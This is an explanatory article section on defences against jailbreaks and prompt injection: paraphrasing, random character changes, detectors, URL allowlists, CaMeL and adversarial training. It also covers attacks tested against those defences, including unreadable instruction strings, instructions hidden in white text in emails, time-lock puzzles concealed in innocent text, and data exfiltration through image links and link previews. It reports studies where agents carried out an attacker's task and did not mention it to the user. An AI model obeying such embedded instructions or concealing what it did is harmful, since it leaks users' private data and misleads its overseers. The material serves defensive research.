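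These results may not carry over to the Imprompter strings. A jailbreak string only has to stop the model from refusing, so it needn't contain a message that a paraphraser could preserve. But an Imprompter string contains an instruction, which a capable paraphraser might recover, as models often recovered the meaning of Duan and colleagues' garbled passages. The assistant would then receive the instruction in plain language, which also worked on LeChat, though less often. A filter placed after the paraphraser would, however, recognise the plain-language version more easily.

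### Splitting the text into different tokens

Retokenisation keeps every character but splits the text into smaller tokens at random. "Studying", for instance, might become "study" and "ing". Training data contains many misspelled and broken words, so models can usually process ordinary text in this form. But an optimised string loses the exact tokens that the search selected.

Splitting the input into unusual tokens was a much weaker defence than paraphrasing in Jain and colleagues' tests. At the best setting, it cut the success rate of GCG strings from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco, but the rate on a third model, Falcon, rose from 70 to 78 per cent. On Vicuna, the success rate of harmful requests without a string also rose, from 6 to 11 per cent. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse requests split in the normal way, so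 unusual tokens make them less likely to refuse.

Vicuna's score on harmless instructions dropped from 54 to 48 per cent, and Guanaco's from 53 to 49 per cent. The text also takes up more tokens, which makes it slower to process. But unlike a paraphrase, it still contains the user's exact words, so names and program code stay intact.

### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used random typing errors to break the string. Their software

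1. makes several copies of the input,
2. changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random,
3. has the model answer every copy,
4. checks which answers break the rules, and
5. returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

GCG strings are very sensitive to changes to their characters. With some kinds of change, altering 10 per cent of a string's characters cut its success rate to below 1 per cent.

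The vote is there because a single copy might escape damage. If α is the probability that the changes break the attack in one copy, and there are N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where the sum runs over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the result is 94 per cent. With α = 0.3, it is only 16 per cent, which is worse than using one copy. The vote therefore helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. They will seldom break a fluent instruction, which a model can understand despite a few typing errors.

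Robey and colleagues calculated α by assuming that a string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters have changed, which they call a simplifying assumption. Cherepanova and Zou's experiments suggest that real strings have no such sharp limit. The formula is a guarantee only for strings that behave as assumed.

Every extra copy requires another answer from the model, and the changes affect the whole input because the software can't locate the string. If each character has a 10 per cent chance of changing, a 20-character email address stays intact in only about one copy in eight. Part numbers and program code are just as vulnerable. Robey and colleagues describe the loss of quality on harmless tasks as modest but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) is less favourable, saying that changing characters can leave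 a model unable to understand an ordinary request. It proposes rewriting the input in several ways that preserve the meaning and taking a vote among the model's answers.

To prevent data theft, the software would have to take the vote on whether an answer contains a suspicious tool call. It would also need to hold back every tool call and picture until the vote was over. Otherwise, one undamaged copy could send the data while the others were still being checked.

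### Removing invisible characters

Clean-up is a kind of rewriting that takes much less computation. The software deletes characters that have no visible shape, or replaces them with a visible marker, before the text reaches the filter or the model. Either method destroys a message written in invisible letters. Deletion also rejoins a word that an attacker has split with a zero-width character, so a search can find the word again.

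Deleting all such characters would damage some legitimate text. Persian and several Indian scripts need them for correct spelling or display, and many combined emoji would split into separate pictures. The Scottish flag, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible letters, so only the black flag would remain. A developer can avoid most of this damage by allowing the known valid combinations and removing these characters everywhere else.

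Look-alike letters need a separate step. The standard procedure for simplifying Unicode text turns decorative versions of a Latin letter into the ordinary one, but it leaves a Cyrillic "о" unchanged because it belongs to another alphabet. Software can replace it in otherwise Latin words, but replacing it everywhere would ruin Russian text. None of these steps would affect Alice's prompt, which consisted of visible characters.

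### Rewriting in later tests

In 2025, Obadinma and Zhu tested paraphrasing and SmoothLLM against attacks on the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B. Most of the attack prompts were fairly fluent, and neither defence helped much. Even without an attack, paraphrasing changed the stated confidence for 34 to 92 per cent of harmless questions, depending on the test, and SmoothLLM changed it for 72 to 100 per cent. Some of these changes were small.

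*Breaking the Assumptions*, the audit of August 2026, tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, from public sources and ran them with and without each defence. The table gives the jailbreaks' average success rate against the five defences that check or rewrite a single prompt.

| Defence | Method | Successful jailbreaks |
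|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Random character changes and a vote over ten copies | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and votes | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites that keep the meaning, and a vote | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks unnatural text | 11.5% |

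The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence, and no defence made much difference on average. Without any defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. These two remained the weakest under every defence.

SmoothLLM's letter changes did not disrupt the role-play prompts, since a scenario with some wrong letters is still the same scenario. The attack's success rate on Phi-4 even rose from 24 to 38 per cent. The researchers suggest that the errors made the requests look less like those the model had learned to refuse.

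Erase-and-Check relies on the harmful request becoming recognisable once the software deletes an attached string, but these prompts had no such string. The result was the same whether the software deleted 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the text, and a prompt's shortened versions were judged either all safe or all unsafe.

Self-Denoised Smoothing lowered Granite's rate from 56 to 28 per cent but raised Phi-4's from 24 to 36. The method may remove part of an attack, but a model that fills gaps in a role-play prompt with suitable words tends to restore the role-play. Semantic Smoothing raised the rate on both models. It has a similar problem, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a fluent attack also preserves the attack.

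The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would provide, because the records come from the same 100 prompts, each run on six models and scored at five thresholds.

The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. The attackers spread each request over four harmless-looking messages, and 2,526 of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12 per cent of those and in 15 per cent of the rest. The researchers count the alarms in the second group as false, but those conversations seem to have been attempted attacks too, so some of the alarms may have been justified. The researchers also report no four-message tests without the monitor, so it is impossible to tell whether it helped.

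The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that defences can make a model less safe. DeepSeek-R1's jailbreak rate rose from 0 to 11 per cent with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4's rose from 0 to 5 per cent with the perplexity filter, but a filter that only blocks prompts cannot create new jailbreaks. Random variation in the models' answers or errors in the automatic scoring probably caused these increases, and might also explain much of Phi-4's 14-point rise with SmoothLLM.

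The audit contained no noise-like strings, so it doesn't contradict the good results of 2023. Its prompts also came from people who weren't trying to beat these particular defences.

### What a trained detector learns

To train a detector, developers collect harmless inputs and known attacks, label them, and adjust a model until it gives the attacks higher scores. The detector then blocks any input that scores above a threshold. Nasr and colleagues examined three such detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. All three were trained on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks or injections, and all three are based on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

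Such a detector can learn that phrases like "ignore previous instructions" are suspicious, and with suitable examples it can also learn to recognise gibberish. But it learns what past attacks looked like. It doesn't find out what a text will do to the assistant, and there are several reasons why the two models might read the same text differently:

- The detector may have a different vocabulary, so the tokens that an attacker optimised for the assistant never reach it in that form.
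- A small detector may not know all the languages and ciphers that a large assistant knows.
- Many detectors can read only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the software has to cut a long page into pieces, and an instruction may be split between two of them.
- The assistant may have tools that the detector lacks, such as the code tool in the Grok case.

A larger language model used as a judge shares more of the assistant's abilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that such guard models add delay, use memory and make a system more complicated to run. Attackers can also target the guard models directly. Some of the GCG strings in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test set had been optimised to get past Llama Guard as well as to jailbreak the assistant.

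Other defences test a text on a second model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it, and the software blocks the text. In principle, this could catch an instruction that no person can read. It would miss a string that affects the assistant's model but not the test model.

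MELON applies a similar idea to agents. It runs the agent normally and records the tool calls, then replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the retrieved text and runs the agent again. If the agent repeats one of the tool calls, something in the retrieved text probably caused it. MELON wouldn't have protected Alice, because the harmful string was in her own message, which the second run leaves out.

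### Attackers who know the defence

Most researchers had tested these defences with fixed collections of known attacks, or with a general search such as GCG that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests show little about how a defence would fare against a determined attacker. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep the attacker's success rate near zero. Most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The table gives their results for the detectors and for MELON.

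| Defence | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Model Armor, a Google product | over 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |
| MELON, attacker unaware of the method | 76% |
| MELON, attacker aware of the method | 95% |

They also got past Data Sentinel in every case. The aim in this test was to make the model do a different task from the one it was given, and it did that task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

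A language model wrote the attacks on the detectors and revised them using the detector's score as feedback. The successful texts often looked like ordinary workplace instructions and presented the harmful step as company policy. A detector that does not know what the user asked for can hardly distinguish such a text from a real policy. A stricter threshold would block many legitimate documents, and the detectors already had more false positives than the other defences.

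People did even better than the automatic search. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they beat every defence they tried. On a selected set of tasks, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every task.

These figures overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues deliberately placed no tight limit on computing power, and a vendor can refuse to reveal its detector's scores. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. But an attacker can practise on any detector whose parameters are public, and needs only one text that works.

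The adapted attacks were mostly readable, so they don't show that an attacker can beat a detector and still hide the instruction from people. None of the 12 defences paraphrased the input or added random errors. The best evidence on those methods is older. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted a version of GCG adapted to it. Jain and colleagues found a weakness in paraphrasing. They optimised a text so that Llama 2 7B, when asked to paraphrase it, produced a chosen sequence of ten tokens. An attacker could in principle use this to deliver an optimised string after the paraphrasing step, but Jain and colleagues had full access to the paraphraser's parameters and did not test the whole attack.

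They had less success when they also gave GCG the goal of low perplexity. At the strongest setting where the jailbreak still worked at all, only about 20 per cent of the strings got past a filter that scored short windows of text. They warned that better search methods might change this. *Claudini* presents better methods but does not test them against filters.

### Is there a limit that no filter can overcome?

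Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models cannot be protected by any filter that is much faster than the model. They assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In the best-known design, the solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. With n = 55, ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the answer is 16. For the large numbers in real puzzles, solvers have no known way to skip steps or divide them among several computers. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 55 is 5 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves a remainder of 24, and dividing 2²⁴ by 55 also leaves 16. When n is the product of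 two enormous primes and the puzzle needs a billion squarings, the shortcut saves nearly all the work.

The attacker locks a harmful instruction with the puzzle's answer and then hides the puzzle in innocent text. The attacker generates this text with a language model, using the puzzle's digits in place of the usual random choice of words. If "sunny" and "cloudy" are equally likely at some point, a 0 could produce "sunny" and a 1 "cloudy". Since the digits look random, the result looks like any other text about the weather. The assistant recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect it.

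The proof depends on several conditions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the assistant.
- Time-lock puzzles really are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to carry a hidden message.
- The filter cannot examine the inside of the assistant's model.
- The assistant looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last condition is the least realistic, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real damage, and cite the flaw that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a system for digital contracts. That is a reason to take the proof seriously, but one case is little evidence of how often such weaknesses cause damage.

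They extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts. Some watermarks are patterns in a text's word choices, designed to survive some editing. If a watermark survives a given kind of edit, an attacker can build a hidden instruction that survives it too. Paraphrasing therefore does not solve the problem in principle, although no current method can produce a watermark that provably survives every rewording.

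For real products, the proof rules out a general guarantee that a fast external filter will catch every harmful prompt, but such a filter might still catch most of the attacks people actually use. The Grok attack is the closest practical case, because the assistant could do a computation that an ordinary input filter doesn't do. Unlike the attacker in the proof, though, the Grok attack left traces that a filter could look for, because the web page openly contained the key and a request to decrypt the text.

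A vendor could also give the filter as much computing power as the assistant. Ball and colleagues object that one might then use the filter as the assistant, and that someone would have to make sure the filter was safe. This objection is strong if the assistant's model is untrustworthy, which is the case they study, but weaker for prompt injection, where the vendor may trust its model and worry only about text from strangers. A second run of the same model could serve as a judge, though it would roughly double the computing required, and a string that works on the assistant might also work on the judge.

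### The value of making attacks more expensive

Jain and colleagues think a defence can be useful even if a powerful enough attacker can beat it. They estimate that optimising a text attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier, so a defence that multiplies the computation again could make the attack impractical for many people. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers know everything about a commercial system. They note that Apple's Face ID gets much of its security from keeping its model's parameters secret.

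*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly accepts that extra safeguards might protect a system in practice without fixing the model's underlying weakness. It also reports Willison's objection from 2022 that such safeguards are security by complexity, which an attacker with enough resources should be able to overcome. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if a group of graphics cards can break it in a day, but they still recommend detectors as one part of a larger system because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

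A longer search deters attackers less when they can reuse the result many times. A jailbreaker who wants one answer may give up if the search takes a day. Someone who plans to steal data can post a single string where thousands of people might copy it, so even a long search takes little time per victim. The vendor can reduce this advantage by regularly changing the filter or the paraphraser, which may force the attacker to search again. Fu and colleagues finished most of their searches in less than a day, so the vendor would have to make such changes very often unless there were a further obstacle.

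## If a hidden instruction gets through, what keeps the data in?

The unreadable Imprompter strings made the agent produce readable web addresses. Alice's name and phone number appeared in the address in plain text, and the address led to a server unrelated to her cover letter. Software that controls where an agent can send data can therefore stop the theft without recognising the prompt.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system limits the refunds. An attack on an agent needs both a way to influence it, such as a web page, and an action that can do harm, such as opening an address. Input filters examine the text, and OpenAI says they usually miss well-developed attacks. Limits on tools and addresses restrict the action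 instead.

### Blocking outside images

Mistral's fix of September 2024 stopped the attack at the point where the browser requests the picture. Microsoft had made a similar change to Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Users lose pictures from other websites, which is a small loss in a chat that is mostly text.

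The block does not stop agents from leaking data when they open web pages themselves, as the ChatGLM and Llama agents did in some of the Imprompter tests. The Record describes an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. An email contained instructions in white text for the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a "lookup" page on the attacker's server. Nakibly and Babo, who found the flaw, said the attack left no network evidence that a business customer could see. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

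Other programs may open an address that the chat window ignores. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that Slack and Discord automatically fetch links posted in a conversation to show a title and preview picture. If a chatbot posts a link containing private data, fetching the preview sends that data to the attacker. PromptArmor notes that this happens as soon as the chatbot replies, without a click. Developers who know about the problem can turn off previews for their bot's messages in Slack.

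### Allowing only approved addresses

A list of approved sites can cover both pictures and browsing tools. The model still writes the attacker's address, but the software does not open it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this defence with an agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a plain-language instruction to send a secret key to the attacker. The table gives the results of 30 runs per defence.

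| Defence | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 67% |
| Markers around the web content | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the markers | 57% |
| List of approved sites | 0% |

With the list of approved sites in place, the model tried to send the key in every run, and the software blocked every attempt. This was an easy test because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's site that no reasonable list would include. They acknowledge that a real attacker could break into an approved site or use one that forwards visitors elsewhere.

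Lan and colleagues also tried checks on the content of the address, but the results are harder to interpret. One check blocked addresses containing words such as "collect" and "steal", and the attacker's address in their sample attack contained "collect". Another blocked long values whose characters looked random, with a threshold of 4 bits of entropy per character. That check couldn't catch a phone number written in digits, because ten digits allow at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per character. The model also made no attempts while this check was on, although the check ran only after the model had written an address. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values, but they don't explain how the check could have affected what it wrote.

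An attacker can also split the data among several requests, so that each contains only a harmless-looking fragment. This made the attack less reliable in the main experiment, where the agent contacted the attacker in 77 per cent of runs when it split the data, compared with 99 per cent when it sent everything at once. A list of approved sites would still block the fragments, because it restricts where requests can go, whatever they contain.

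The list inconveniences users who want to visit sites that aren't on it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

### Refusing addresses that the model composed

OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the site. It runs a crawler, a program that collects public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that the crawler has already collected. Otherwise, the software makes the agent try another site or shows the user a warning.

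This would probably have stopped the request in Alice's case. The model had only just written the address containing her phone number, so no crawler could have seen it. The Embrace The Red blogger believes ChatGPT also trusts any address the user has typed. That exception shouldn't have helped the attacker, because Alice's string contained only the start of the address and the model added the rest.

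This protection inconveniences users who want a page that is new or private, such as a document a colleague shared by link. Some information can still escape through the choice of address. For example, a prompt could make the model open one public page if the user has mentioned an illness and a different one otherwise. Both addresses would pass the check, but the attacker would learn whether the user had mentioned an illness. Embrace The Red suggests that the software refuse to open the same address twice in a session, which would make longer leaks harder.

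A check also protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first version of its check that December, but left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps. It strengthened the check around August 2025.

### Asking the user first

When ChatGPT's software detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Alice couldn't have understood the prompt, so a warning containing her own phone number would have been the first sign of the attack she could read. An attacker could try to keep users from recognising their data by having the model encode it, though a warning full of gibberish might also lead people to refuse the transfer.

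Lan and colleagues object that asking the user about every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that people can't easily judge a request presented as a "connectivity check". A warning is more useful if it appears rarely and shows the actual data that would be sent.

It also matters whether the software or the model decides when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the model when to ask. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions.

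| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, but it did not reduce data leaks from GPT-6 Astra. A hidden prompt that takes control of a model might make the model ignore the policy, but the prompt can't switch off a check that runs outside the model.

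### Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls

All of these defences let the model write the attacker's tool call and then try to stop its effects. CaMeL, a design from 2025, aims to prevent retrieved text from causing the call. One model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web page or email and returns only values to fill gaps in the plan. If the user asks for the weather in the city mentioned in a friend's email, the email can change the city, but it can't make the system message a stranger instead.

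Lan and colleagues propose a related method called taint tracking, which they did not test. The software marks all text from the web as untrusted, along with anything that text influences. Before a marked value reaches a tool that can contact the internet, the software blocks it, asks the user or records the event. But a language model reads everything as one sequence, so it is hard to tell which parts of the web page influenced which parts of its output. A cautious system would mark nearly everything the model writes after reading a page, and the user would again face constant warnings.

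Separating planning from reading avoids much of this problem, but it rules out some useful requests. An agent can't plan how to "do what this email asks" without reading the email. Even with the separation, an email's author can supply false values, such as the wrong city.

The separation alone would have done little to protect Alice, because the planning model would have treated the pasted string as her own request. The system would also have needed a rule about where her personal data could go, applied to pictures as well as tools.

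### A banking agent in Zurich

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) write in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* that designs like CaMeL had not been systematically tested against the theft of data that an agent sees while working. They tested simpler defences on a fictitious banking agent. While the agent carried out one of 16 tasks for a customer, it came across a plain-English instruction to email some of the customer's data to an attacker.

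The attack succeeded about 20 per cent of the time against most of the six models, and 40 per cent against Llama 4. The type of data made a large difference. When the instruction asked for details such as the account balance and address but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93 per cent of cases. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When it asked for the password and one other detail, some models sent the other detail and withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo (in three of the 16 tasks) and Llama 4 (in two) gave the password away.

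Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training makes models less likely to reveal passwords. It evidently did much less to protect the kind of data that Alice lost.

On GPT-4o, an injection detector and a method that repeats the user's request after every tool call both reduced the attack's success rate to zero. A tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools that the task requires, reduced the rate to 3.1 per cent. The test covered only 64 combinations of task and attack, so 3.1 per cent means two successes, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

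When the researchers expanded the test to 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15 per cent of the time on average without defences, and no defence stopped them all. The detector and the tool filter still stopped nearly all of them, but repeating the user's request became much less effective. All the defences made the agent complete fewer tasks even when there was no attack.

Of the three, only the tool filter restricts what the agent can do. It stops the attack at the tool call, because an agent without an email tool can't send an email. It doesn't provide this protection if the customer's own task involves sending one. The study also assumed that users don't copy prompts from untrusted sources, so it doesn't cover a case like Alice's.

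### Would the user notice?

An attack does less damage if the agent mentions it, since the user can then change a password or call the bank. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces an attack designed to go unmentioned. On the open model Qwen3-235B, up to 33.7 per cent of attempts succeeded without the agent mentioning the attack in its final reply, 3.3 percentage points more than with the best earlier attack.

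*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) appears to be a fuller version of the same study, and it gives different figures. Its tests covered 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. The table compares the new attack with an earlier one that poses as an urgent message from the user.

| Model | Earlier attack, all successes | Earlier attack, silent | New attack, all successes | New attack, silent |
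|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

The new attack produced more silent successes than the earlier one on all four models, but on three of them this was because it succeeded more often. On Qwen3, for example, 79 per cent of the earlier attack's successes were silent, compared with 65 per cent of the new one's. The silent share rose only on Llama, from 54 to 73 per cent. Many agents therefore did not mention an attack even when it was not designed to be silent.

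Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the agent did its tasks. An agent's final reply tends to describe the last thing it did, so it can leave out the attacker's task without any intention to deceive. In 68 per cent of the silent cases, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's, while in 71 per cent of the disclosed cases it stopped after the attacker's task.

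A defence can lower an attack's success rate without making the remaining successes easier to notice. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's request, reduced the new attack's success rate on Qwen3 from 55.4 to 11.2 per cent, but nearly all the remaining successes were silent. The judge looked only for signs of the attack in the reply, so it would presumably count an empty reply like Alice's as silent too. A record of tool calls or a warning from the software is therefore a better safeguard than the agent's own account of its work.

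### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers also train models to follow the user's request even when a document contains other instructions. Google DeepMind described its method in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). The company used an automated attacker to write effective injections for realistic situations, and trained Gemini to ignore them and answer the original request, IT Brief New Zealand reports. In an email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

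OpenAI uses a language model called GPT-Red to attack its own models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers found one in 13 per cent. The company then trains its new models to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

Recent models do much better than Gemini 2.5 did. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system card, as The Decoder reports them.

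| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several developers. Its 15-attempt figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That chance was 27.0 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have used the same version of the test, so the difference between 8.5 and 2.0 per cent is weak evidence that Claude is safer. Both companies released newer models, GPT-6.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026.

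Lan and colleagues had suggested that more capable models might be easier to attack because they follow instructions more reliably. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 suggest the opposite, at least for the kinds of attack tested. But if even a 0.21 per cent success rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker would have about two victims for every 1,000 agents that read the same page.

### Do these tests include unreadable strings?

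OpenAI doesn't mention unreadable strings in its account of GPT-6 Astra's prompt-injection tests. GPT-Red probably writes few of them because it is a language model. The reported results for Claude don't show whether Anthropic tested such strings.

The tests described in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* come closest to Imprompter, because the attacks must work on conversations the attacker has never seen. Shi and colleagues added gibberish made of random tokens to some attacks, but a person could still read the plain request before it.

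So none of these figures measures how often a leading model obeys a fully unreadable instruction. A test that put such strings in web pages and emails would still not cover Alice's situation, because she pasted the string herself.
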